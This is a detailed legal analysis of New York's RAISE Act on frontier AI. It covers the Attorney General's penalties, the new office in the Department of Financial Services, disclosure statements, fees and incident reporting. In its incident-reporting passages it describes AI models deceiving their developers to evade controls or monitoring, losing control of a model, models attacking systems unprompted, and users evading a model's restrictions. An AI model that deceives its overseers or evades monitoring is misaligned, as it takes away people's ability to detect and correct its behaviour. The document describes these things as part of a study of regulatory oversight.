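The patchwork argument is strongest for definitions, deadlines and paperwork. A developer saves money if one framework satisfies two states, and Atleson expected companies that already complied with California's law to be "most of the way there" in New York. The argument is weak for equal fines, because a company can obey the same rule in both states at no extra cost even if the fine for breaking it is ten times as large in one of them.

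Leading the Future's claim about China depends on how much the June bill would have slowed developers. Having to write a safety protocol would hardly have slowed them, because the biggest companies had already promised to write one. The deployment ban could have delayed a release, as it was meant to. Whether the delay would have been worth it depends on how dangerous the model was, which the fund left out of its argument.

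### Does the result exceed California's law?

The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that the legislators had shown California's law to be a first step, not a limit. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws eight days before the signing, and Bores also described the signing as a defeat for that effort.

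Their comparison with California is largely fair. In the Senate press release, they listed the dedicated office and its rulemaking power, the fees that fund it, the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, the duty to report on reasonable belief, and the $3 million cap for repeat violations. The office is probably the most important of these. Borgia called the choice of the Department of Financial Services as overseer "extremely significant" because he considers it one of the most aggressive technology regulators in the country.

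The requirement to describe a framework "in detail" may matter less than the sponsors hoped. Atleson thought a framework might look no different without those two words. The sponsors' list also omits whistleblower protections, which are in California's law but not New York's.

The sponsors were comparing the final Act with Hochul's first offer, and it is a clear improvement on that. But it is much weaker than the bill both houses had passed six months earlier, both on penalties and on the power to stop a release. City & State's headline was accurate in calling the rules "watered down" and in crediting lawmakers with "some wins".

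### Did lobbying cause the changes?

Several accounts attribute the weakening to industry pressure. Berman and Oberfield wrote that technology companies "aggressively asserted their views" and that this led Hochul to temper the bill. Andrews also attributed the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wishes. Both are plausible, but neither cites a meeting, a letter or an official's statement linking a particular change to a particular request.

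The documents don't establish whether lobbying persuaded Hochul. She objected in writing to the bill's vagueness, publicly favoured a common standard with California, and signed a replacement based on California's text. The industry wanted much the same thing, so lobbying may have persuaded her, but she may also have disliked the June bill for her own reasons and used California's text as a ready-made alternative. City & State reports that AI developers had already secured significant changes to California's bill. If so, they influenced New York's law partly through California's, regardless of what they said to Hochul.

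Berman and Oberfield report "strong efforts" to extend the deadline for incident reports to as many as fifteen days, but those efforts failed.

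## What can the Attorney General punish, and by how much?

Section 1427 of the final Act contains the penalties that came out of the negotiations. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for four kinds of failure, and a judge can then order the developer to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). In November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

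The June 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this article" (quoted in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422*, 2026), so a breach of any duty would have been enough. Under section 1427, she has to show one of the four listed failures, and causing a disaster is not among them. The section would provide no penalty if a model helped someone kill a hundred people but its developer had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time. A developer that breaks its framework can owe $1 million even if nobody gets hurt.

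### The four failures

The Attorney General can sue a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. This covers the framework and any material change to it, the transparency reports, and the summaries of risks from internal use. Because the document must be "compliant", a developer violates the Act if it publishes a transparency report on time but leaves out required information, such as how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Heavy redaction could also be a violation, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows only "necessary" redactions, for listed reasons that the developer has to explain.

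She can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework. For example, an executive might tell a newspaper that outside experts tested a released model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, when they had tested only an earlier version with stronger safeguards. That could be a violation even though the statement wasn't in an official filing.

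The final Act is stricter here than print A of the 2025 bill. In the copy of print A published by the New York State Senate, the ban covered only what a developer said "knowingly" in or about documents that the bill required. But print A also explicitly banned omissions, while the final Act bans only statements. A developer that says nothing about a danger therefore does not violate this rule, although one that tells a half-truth might.

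A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who relied on a written summary from the testing team would probably be protected. An executive who sincerely believed the statement but never asked anyone who would know might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. The Act does not specify whether the developer has to prove the defence or the state has to disprove it.

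The Attorney General can also punish a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident or for reporting it late. Suppose engineers confirm on Monday morning that a model deceived the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has until Thursday morning to tell the DIGIT Office. If it waits until the following Monday, it has violated the Act. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within twenty-four hours.

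The DIGIT Office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard commits "a violation of this article", but that is not automatically one of the four punishable failures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes it as a violation of the incident-reporting section, which would make it punishable. This is probably right, because the rule about federal standards is in that section. Davis Polk noted that no such federal standard existed, so the question is hypothetical for now.

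Finally, the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework. For example, a developer breaks the law if its framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release, and it releases one while the laboratory is still testing. The New York Governor's December 2025 press release described penalties only for missing reports and false statements.

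### How severe is a violation?

A judge sets the penalty "based on the severity of the violation". The June 2025 bill used the same basis, and neither text lists any factors to consider. A judge could reasonably consider how much danger the failure created, how long it lasted and whether the company hid it. Leaving the model's supported languages out of a transparency report is a violation, but a judge seems very unlikely to impose a $1 million penalty for it.

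A developer may also argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. This would mostly affect the size of the penalty, because none of the four failures depends on harm. If thieves stole a model and people died as a result, the developer could blame the thieves for the deaths but would still be responsible for failing to report them.

### When does the $3 million cap apply?

The Act does not define a "subsequent" violation, so both readings of the June 2025 bill remain possible, with smaller sums at stake. If any later violation counts, even within the same lawsuit, the maximum for *n* violations is

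$1 million + (*n* − 1) × $3 million.

If a court must already have found an earlier violation, the maximum before that finding is *n* × $1 million. A developer that commits one failure of each kind before anyone sues would face up to $10 million under the first reading and $4 million under the second.

The developer's best argument is that the purpose of tripling a penalty is to punish a company that did not learn from its first one, and a company that has not yet been to court has had no first penalty to learn from. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says the higher tier is for "repeat violations", which is consistent with this argument but does not settle whether a judgment has to come first.

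The state has the better argument from the wording. "Subsequent" ordinarily means later, and section 1427 mentions no earlier judgment. It also sets the higher cap "per subsequent violation", so the drafters expected there might be several.

Other New York laws are clearer about what increases a penalty. New York State Senate's *Section 538-A* also triples the penalty, from $1,000 to as much as $3,000 per violation, but for "a pattern or practice" of violations, which the state could presumably prove in a single case. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 460-I*, a criminal provision, sets a higher fine for a "second or subsequent offense" and imposes its penalties "upon conviction", which makes it easier to argue that the higher fine requires an earlier conviction.

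The later violation apparently does not have to be the same kind as the first. Counsel Stack's *§ 69-VV* (2026) reproduces the penalties for the alarm-installation trade, where the fine rises for "a second such violation". Section 1427 omits the word "such", so a late incident report could count as a subsequent violation after a misleading interview.

If a court did require an earlier judgment, the Attorney General would have a reason to sue early over something small, because winning even $50,000 would triple the cap on penalties for the developer's later violations. The developer would have a reason to settle without admitting a violation, and then argue that no court had found one.

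### Is a continuing failure one violation or many?

The number of violations could matter much more than the cap on each. Suppose a developer operates for a hundred days without publishing a framework. It has failed to publish one document, which suggests one violation and a maximum of $1 million. But if every day is a new violation, the maximum is $298 million, or $100 million if a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a judgment on an earlier one.

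The daily count is hard to defend. The next section, *Section 1428* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets a $1,000 penalty "for each day" that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement. Section 1427 has no such phrase, and a court would probably conclude that the legislature left it out on purpose. It would also be odd if a missing web page carried a larger penalty than any other violation of the Act.

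Counting violations by document is more natural. A developer that releases three models without transparency reports has failed to publish three documents, and one that conducts quarterly internal risk assessments but sends no summaries for a year has failed to send four. The table shows the maximum penalties if a single lawsuit covers all the violations.

| What the developer did | Violations | Maximum if "subsequent" needs an earlier judgment | Maximum if it just means later |
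|---|---|---|---|
| No framework for 100 days, counted once | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| No framework for 100 days, counted daily | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |
| Three models without transparency reports | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Four missing quarterly summaries | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |

False statements and broken promises are harder to count. If an executive repeats a false claim in five interviews, the state could count five statements and seek up to $13 million, while the company could count one, for up to $1 million. A single hasty release might break three promises in a framework, on testing, safeguards and board approval, but the company would argue that one bad decision should count as one violation.

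Legislators have addressed this problem in other laws. The school bus law in Counsel Stack's *§ 199-P* (2026) seems to count each noncompliant sale separately. A provision on homes reproduced by FindLaw (2026) allows a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, with a $5,000 limit on the total for several violations involving the same home. Section 1427 specifies neither how to count violations nor a limit on the total penalty. A judge who accepted a high count could still keep the total down by finding each violation minor.

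### Missing disclosure statements and future regulations

A large frontier developer that does not file its disclosure statement can owe the DIGIT Office $1,000 a day. It is less clear whether the Attorney General could also treat the statement as a missing document and sue over it. After 100 days, the developer would owe $100,000 if only the daily penalty applied, and up to $1.1 million if the Attorney General's penalty applied too. If the developer already had a violation, the total could reach $3.1 million.

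The state could argue that a disclosure statement is a document and that filing it with an office means transmitting it. The daily penalty is also "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, so the legislature expected some overlap. The developer would reply that under the Act, developers "publish" frameworks, "transmit" summaries and "file" disclosure statements, and that section 1427 covers only the first two verbs. National Law Review calls the two sets of penalties "distinct enforcement provisions", which is true but does not rule out using both. The state's reading seems slightly stronger, because the clause on additional penalties would otherwise have little effect.

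It is also unclear whether the Attorney General can punish a developer for filing a statement that gives false information about its owners. The rule on misleading statements would not normally apply, because a false list of owners is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would have to argue instead that the statement was not a "compliant document".

It is also unclear whether section 1427 covers reports required only by regulation. The DIGIT Office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring more reports. Suppose it requires a follow-up report thirty days after every incident, and a developer refuses to send one. Section 1427 covers documents required "under this article". If that includes documents required by a regulation that the article authorises, the developer could owe $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. If it includes only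 documents named in the article itself, the developer would owe nothing under this section.

The broad reading is more sensible, since a power to require reports would do little if developers could ignore the requirement without penalty. But a developer could reasonably reply that the legislature expressly made missing a designated federal standard a violation of the article and did not do the same for breaking the office's own rules. Even under the broad reading, if a regulation required developers to let inspectors into their offices, refusing would be punishable here only if the developer's framework had promised to admit them, because a refusal would not involve a missing document, an unreported incident or a false statement.

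### Duties without a penalty

Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but section 1427 does not penalise them for failing to do so. Suppose two laboratories, one with $400 million in revenue last year and the other with $600 million, each discover that the theft of their model's weights caused a death, and neither reports it. Under this section, the larger one could owe $1 million and the smaller one would owe nothing.

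Davis Polk noticed part of this gap, writing that the Act provides no enforcement against frontier developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is right only for the smaller developers. The Attorney General could sue a large frontier developer, because the rule against such statements applies to all frontier developers, including large ones, and section 1427 covers any statement that breaks it.

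The usual reason for sparing smaller companies, that a fine or a compliance department might ruin them, is not very convincing here. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to report a death. A low cap on fines for smaller developers would have protected them while keeping their duties enforceable under this section.

Large developers also have duties that are not on the list of punishable violations. They must keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years. Deleting one is not a failure to publish or transmit, even though it could destroy the best evidence that the published version was misleading. They must also review their frameworks every year, but the Attorney General can punish a skipped review only if the framework itself promised one.

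Section 1427 does not authorise an injunction. Under section 538-a, the Attorney General can sue to stop a violation and recover the state's legal costs. Another part of the General Business Law lets her stop violations and seek restitution, even though the penalty is only $500 per violation. To stop violations of the RAISE Act, she would need to find the power in some other law. Under section 1427 alone, a developer that refused to publish a framework could pay its $1 million penalty and still not publish one. She would then have to sue again, for up to $3 million.

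### Holding a developer to its own promises

The rule that a developer must follow its own framework is the closest the final Act comes to regulating how developers build and release models, but how much it requires depends on what they write. Consider two hypothetical promises:

- "We will not release a model until an independent laboratory has confirmed that our safeguards block at least 99 per cent of its test requests for help with biological weapons."
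- "Before release, we take appropriate steps to assess and reduce biological risks."

To prove a breach of the first, the Attorney General needs the release date and the laboratory's results. For the second, she has to persuade a judge that the company's steps were not appropriate, probably against the company's own experts. She would have had to make much the same argument about "unreasonable risk" under the June 2025 bill, but now the company has chosen the standard.

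The good-faith defence does not apply to broken promises, and the breach does not have to be material. A company that honestly misreads its own testing schedule has still violated the Act, although the penalty should be small. National Law Review sensibly advises developers to make their public commitments match their actual practice, but a company can also do this by promising less.

The state can combat vagueness mainly through the requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten listed matters. If a framework said only that the company takes appropriate steps, the Attorney General could argue that it did not comply and seek up to $1 million without proving that the company broke any promise. This should deter developers from writing the vaguest frameworks.

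A framework can be detailed without committing the company to much. It could describe a safety committee, its members, its meetings and the evidence it considers, and then let the committee approve any release it thinks justified. That description would arguably satisfy the Act, and the company could breach the framework only by skipping the procedure. A requirement that outsiders be able to check compliance would have made this harder, but the sponsors dropped it in print B and the final Act does not restore it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* still listed the requirement in January 2026.

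A developer can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days, though this would not obviously excuse a breach of the earlier version.

Companies may still make precise promises, because customers, employees and other governments want them. The Act makes a broken promise hard to hide, because each transparency report must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework for that model. If a company skipped a promised test and admits it, the Attorney General has evidence of a first violation. If the company claims to have done the test, the false statement is another violation, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $4 million if a later violation can count as subsequent without a judgment on the earlier one.

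## What can the new office in the Department of Financial Services do by itself?

Unlike the Attorney General, the DIGIT Office can impose a penalty without going to court. It must first give notice and hold a hearing, and it can penalize only failures involving the disclosure statement and the fee assessment. The main penalty is $1,000 a day, so a large frontier developer that went a full year without filing would owe $365,000.

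The final Act refers to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks, insurers and virtual-currency businesses, but does not call it DIGIT. The office reports to the superintendent, who heads the department. Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026 as a "central, authoritative body" for digital safety and technology, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). She also wanted it to coordinate state policy on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, so the RAISE Act is only part of its job.

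### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer must give the office the names it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and any New York offices, and three contacts. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state, but the Act does not require anyone to answer them.

The developer must also identify its owners. A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it only has to name owners with at least 50 per cent. An investor with 12 per cent of a private laboratory would therefore be named in its statement, but normally would not be once the laboratory went public.

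Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The Act sets no deadline for reporting a change. Read literally, it could make a private developer's statement out of date on the day a new investor's stake passes 5 per cent, and the daily penalty could start. The office could solve this with a rule that gives developers, say, thirty days to report a change.

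The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office could argue that this lets it add questions, for example about which models a developer is training. If so, a developer that left an answer blank would not have filed the required statement and could owe $1,000 a day. The developer would reply that the Act lists what the statement has to identify and deals with safety information elsewhere. The office's argument seems strong for questions about identity and ownership, but weak for questions about safety tests.

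The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. Few companies are large frontier developers, so a missing name would be easy to notice. The list cannot include contact details, but the Act does not forbid including the developers' owners. The Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request a disclosure statement, although the ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would still apply.

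### The fee assessment

Where the final Act says that the department assesses developers, it means that the department charges them for the cost of administering the law. Many readers probably took the word to mean "evaluate" when the New York Governor's Office announced in December 2025 that the new office "will assess large frontier developers".

Developers pay "pro rata shares" of those costs, but the Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act. If that were a typical year's cost and five developers split it equally, each would pay $2.08 million. If the department instead divided it in proportion to revenue, a developer with 60 per cent of the group's revenue would pay $6.24 million and one with 1 per cent would pay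 $104,000.

For unpaid fees, the office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" instead of the daily penalty. This could mean the debt itself, in which case a developer that withheld $2.08 million would eventually pay $2.08 million and lose nothing by waiting. Or it could mean a penalty on top of the debt, for a total of $4.16 million. The second reading fits the wording better, because the amount is "in addition to any other penalty or liability" and the fee is already a liability.

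A developer could not avoid the fee by refusing to file, because all large frontier developers owe it, not just those on the list. In the equal-split example, the fee is more than five times the penalty for a year without a filing.

### Is the disclosure statement a licence?

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the office has no stated power to refuse a statement, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Even a developer with a very poor safety record can comply by filling in the form accurately and paying.

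The department's rules for virtual-currency businesses, which it issued in 2015 as Part 200 of its regulations, show what a real licence adds.

| | Licensed virtual-currency business | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before it can operate | The department investigates the applicant and can refuse it | It files a statement and pays its share |
| New products | It needs written approval for a materially new product | It needs no approval for a new model |
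| Inspection | The department examines it at least every two years | The Act provides for no inspections |
| Serious failures | The department can suspend or revoke the licence after a hearing | The office can penalise only failures to file accurately or pay |

The department used several of these powers against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange it had licensed in 2017. Its examiners found weaknesses in how the company screened customers and monitored transactions for signs of crime, and the department then opened an investigation. By late 2021, Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. In early 2022, before the investigation ended, the department installed an independent monitor at the company. In a January 2023 consent order, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and to spend another $50 million on compliance over two years.

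The DIGIT Office could not do the same with an AI developer. Under the Act, it has no examiners to send in, so it might never learn of a comparable backlog, and it cannot install a monitor. The daily penalty it can impose would take about 137 years to add up to $50 million.

The ban on operating without a filing still has some force, because a developer that ignores it is breaking the law from the first day, which could cause trouble with investors, insurers and government customers. But the Act itself provides no way to make the developer stop. The developer could keep its models running and pay $1,000 a day, a rate that doesn't rise over time. With $500 million in annual revenue, it would take in about $1,000 every minute.

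The developer can contest the penalty at the hearing and could then ask a court to review the result. Delaying the hearing would gain it little, since the penalty covers every day without a filing, not just the days after the office sends its notice. It might have a better argument based on a drafting error, since the penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. But a court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because no other reading makes much sense of the section.

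### Can the department use its other powers?

The Coinbase case supports Michael Borgia's view of the department as an aggressive regulator, but Coinbase had a licence it could lose. The department has much less power over AI developers under the RAISE Act. Its officials have experience writing detailed technical rules, though, and a developer may cooperate simply to avoid a quarrel with them. If a developer's corporate group includes a licensed payments business, the group has more at stake, although the department would need a reason connected with that business to act against the licence.

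The department might find some of the missing powers in the Financial Services Law, the 2011 statute that created it. Section 306 of that law lets the superintendent subpoena witnesses and documents, and the department has subpoenaed companies it did not license. In August 2013, it subpoenaed twenty-two companies and investors involved in virtual currencies, almost two years before it issued licensing rules for that industry.

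Those companies were at least arguably in finance. The Financial Services Law is mostly about financial products and services, and training an AI model is not a financialService or product. The state's best argument would be that section 301 also recognises powers reasonably implied by other applicable laws, and that officials cannot administer the RAISE Act unless they can check what developers tell them. A developer would answer that section 301 concerns financial services, and that the legislature listed the office's powers in the RAISE Act and left out subpoenas. The developer's argument seems stronger, at least for documents about safety.

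The office has a clearer power to demand evidence once it has called a hearing. The State Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how New York agencies make decisions, generally lets the official who presides over a hearing issue subpoenas. In a hearing on a false list of owners, for example, the office could demand shareholder records. It would have trouble demanding safety tests, because it cannot hold a penalty hearing on whether a model is safe.

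The office does not seem able to use the Financial Services Law to halt a model either. Section 309 lets the superintendent ask a court for an injunction, but it is aimed at violations of the financial services, banking and insurance laws, and the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law.

### Writing rules

The office's broadest power is probably its authority under section 1429 to adopt regulations implementing the Act. It also "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The section gives three examples: information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and submission of frontier AI frameworks to the office. Until the office requires those submissions, it has to rely on the same redacted frameworks that the public can read.

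"May consider" is most naturally read to mean that the office can impose new reporting requirements once it has decided that they would help. A developer that disliked a new rule could argue that "may consider" does not mean "may adopt", but that reading would make the sentence nearly pointless, since officials need no permission to consider something.

Section 1429 less clearly allows rules about how developers build their models. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could plausibly require developers to report whether they can shut a model down. But requiring them to install a switch would be a safety standard, and section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication when it allows the office to go beyond the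 Act's existing duties.

New York's courts also limit what an agency can do under a general power to make rules. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on restrictions of their own. A rule requiring yearly outside audits would be open to the same objection, because the sponsors of the RAISE Act dropped audits before the vote.

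The office might achieve more by explaining duties already in the Act. For example, it could adopt a rule that a framework describes a safeguard "in detail" only if an outsider could check whether the developer had used it. The Attorney General could then argue that a framework that failed this test did not comply with the Act, and sue over it. This would in effect set a minimum standard for frameworks, even though the office cannot reject one. Developers would point out that the sponsors removed a very similar requirement in print B. That would be a serious objection, but the final Act's words "in detail" must require something, and the office has to administer them.

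The office can penalise someone for breaking such a rule only if the rule concerns the disclosure statement. For any other rule, it would have to persuade the Attorney General to sue.

By late November 2026, the office had issued guidance but apparently had not proposed any regulations. The National Law Review compliance guide mentions only guidance, such as an instruction to send summaries of internal risks within thirty days of each quarter's end. Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, the public normally has at least sixty days to comment on a proposed rule. A rule proposed in December therefore could not take effect until weeks after the Act does, unless the department adopted it as an emergency measure.

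### Referring cases to the Attorney General

The office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. It "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate", so it must consider a referral but can decide against one. The Act sets no deadline for the decision and does not require the office to record its reasons. Since the reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, outsiders would struggle to learn what the office had not passed on.

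The clause is also a poor fit for the violations the Attorney General can punish, because it covers only documents the office has received, and a developer often breaks the law by not sending one. The office may tell her about a missing report, but the Act does not require it to consider doing so. She does not have to wait for a referral, and her new AI unit will also investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

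There is a reasonable case for letting the office decide whether to refer a matter to a prosecutor. If every report went directly to a prosecutor, developers might have their lawyers remove everything the law did not strictly require. With a choice, the office can first call the developer and ask for a corrected report, then refer the matter if the developer refuses. This is roughly how Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to behave. For most breaches of the Act, referral is the only next step the office has. But if the office handled everything privately, developers would stop taking the possibility of referral seriously, and the public might not find out about the breaches.

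The office will publish an annual report starting in 2028. The report will do little to expose individual developers, because the office must anonymise and aggregate the incident information it contains. The office can also use the report to recommend changes to the Act, which could include stronger powers for itself.

### What the state has built so far

Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman is the deputy director for the RAISE Act and had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The radio station WRFA reported that department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow. Finance.ua noted that the state had not given the office's final size.

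The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The department wants large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day the duty begins. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that the state might act against developers that fail to register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how. Under section 1428, the office itself would respond with a notice, a hearing and the daily penalty.

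On the same day, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. More than eighty researchers will test AI systems independently, and the state has announced $55 million in donations and capital for the work. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, as Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reported. The researchers will use Empire AI's computers. Empire AI is a partnership with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment.

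The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research plans to examine whether users can manipulate AI systems, and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The centre will also help the DIGIT Office review developers' frameworks. This could partly make up for the office's lack of staff, since judging whether a safeguard against biological weapons is adequate takes specialists whom a financial regulator is unlikely to employ.

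The final Act does not mention the centre or give it any right to see a developer's models or records. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identified this as a possible gap, because the centre's researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. They can presumably test a released model as customers, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, even if the developer's own staff already use it every day.

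The office could share some confidential material with the centre, but the Act limits access to the summaries of internal risks to "personnel authorized to know the information" and allows the office to pass them on only to "governmental entities". Binghamton University might qualify because the state runs it, but researchers employed by private universities are less likely to. These limits don't apply to the published frameworks. If the researchers conclude that a framework is too vague, the office can ask the developer to rewrite it, or can take the matter to the Attorney General.

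## What will the state be told, and is it enough to start a case?

The DIGIT Office and the Attorney General can act only on what they know, and the final Act does not give either of them inspectors. Apart from the documents that developers publish and the disclosure statement, the state will mostly rely on these reports:

| Report | Who makes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | 72 hours | DIGIT Office |
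| Incident that puts lives at imminent risk | Any frontier developer | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | DIGIT Office |
| Suspected incident | Any member of the public | None | DIGIT Office |

### The seventy-two-hour clock

Under the codified text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period can start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

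Suppose an engineer finds records at noon on Monday that make an incident very likely, and the company's safety committee confirms it at noon on Friday. The report is due at noon on Thursday if the deadline runs from the engineer's discovery, or at noon the following Monday if it runs from the committee's decision. The Act joins the two deadlines with "or" and does not specify which applies when they differ. A developer could argue that meeting either is enough, but a court would probably apply the earlier one, because otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its committee's decision. National Law Review advises developers to assess, while they investigate, whether they already have a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, because they cannot always wait for final confirmation.

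A company with strong evidence of an incident would still miss the reporting deadline if it refused to draw the obvious conclusion, because the test is what the facts would justify believing. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, but a developer might argue that one odd log entry seen by a junior engineer was not enough to justify believing an incident had occurred.

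The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The last item was not in the June 2025 bill. Neither version requires the report to say when the developer learned of the incident, although the state needs that date to tell whether the report is late. A report filed on 20 March about an incident on 1 March could be on time or more than two weeks late, depending on when the developer learned of it. The office could probably add this requirement by regulation, using its power to require more reporting.

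A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but it does not have to. If the first report describes a minor injury and the developer finds out a month later that the victim died, the Act does not clearly require it to tell the office.

### When lives are at risk

If a developer discovers that an incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an authority suited to the danger within 24 hours. That authority need not be the DIGIT Office. According to Infobae, the Department of Financial Services says on its website that this urgent warning does not replace the report to the state. A developer might still argue that calling the police satisfies both requirements, because the 72-hour rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one.

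The 24-hour rule applies only to danger from a critical safety incident, and most kinds of incident require that someone has already been hurt. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer learns that they plan to use the model in an attack the next day. Since nobody has died or been injured yet, the theft is not a critical safety incident, and the Act does not require a warning. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws may require it.

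### Summaries of internal risks and reports from the public

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The state would learn about such a model from incident reports only after something had gone wrong, but it could learn about it earlier from the summaries of internal risks.

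The department wants each summary within thirty days of the quarter's end, so the one for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can propose a different schedule in writing, but the office has to agree to it.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* relays the state's September announcement, which described the duty as filing "quarterly assessments". The Act requires only summaries, which could leave out most of the evidence. It requires a summary of "any assessment", which suggests that a developer that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send. The developer's framework limits how often this can happen, because it must describe how the developer assesses internal risks. A developer that commits to an assessment every quarter breaks its framework by skipping one, but if it commits to only one a year, the office may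 receive nothing new for nine months.

The public will also be able to report incidents once the Act is in effect, according to the department, which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office must review what developers send but "may" review what the public sends. That discretion makes sense for a small office that could receive thousands of complaints about chatbots. It would be a mistake to use it to ignore a developer's own engineer, who would be reporting as a member of the public and might be the only person willing to contradict the company.

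### Which events dropped out

The June 2025 bill required reports of *safety incidents*. A safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of warning sign: a model doing something no user had requested; the theft, escape, accidental release or misuse of a model's weights; a critical failure of controls; or unauthorised use of a model. A warning sign counted even if nobody was hurt, but only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

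The final Act, as set out in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a *critical safety incident* as any of these:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
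- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the item on deception clearly covers a warning sign when no one has been hurt yet. The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical events.

| Event | June 2025 bill | Final Act |
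|---|---|---|
| An employee publishes a model's weights by mistake, and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| A model attacks a company's computers without being asked to | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes qualifying harm or involves deception of the developer |
| A software fault switches off a developer's safeguards for a week | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable unless qualifying harm follows |
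| A user evades a model's restrictions and makes a weapon that kills forty people | Probably reportable as unauthorised use | Probably not reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person is injured | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable |

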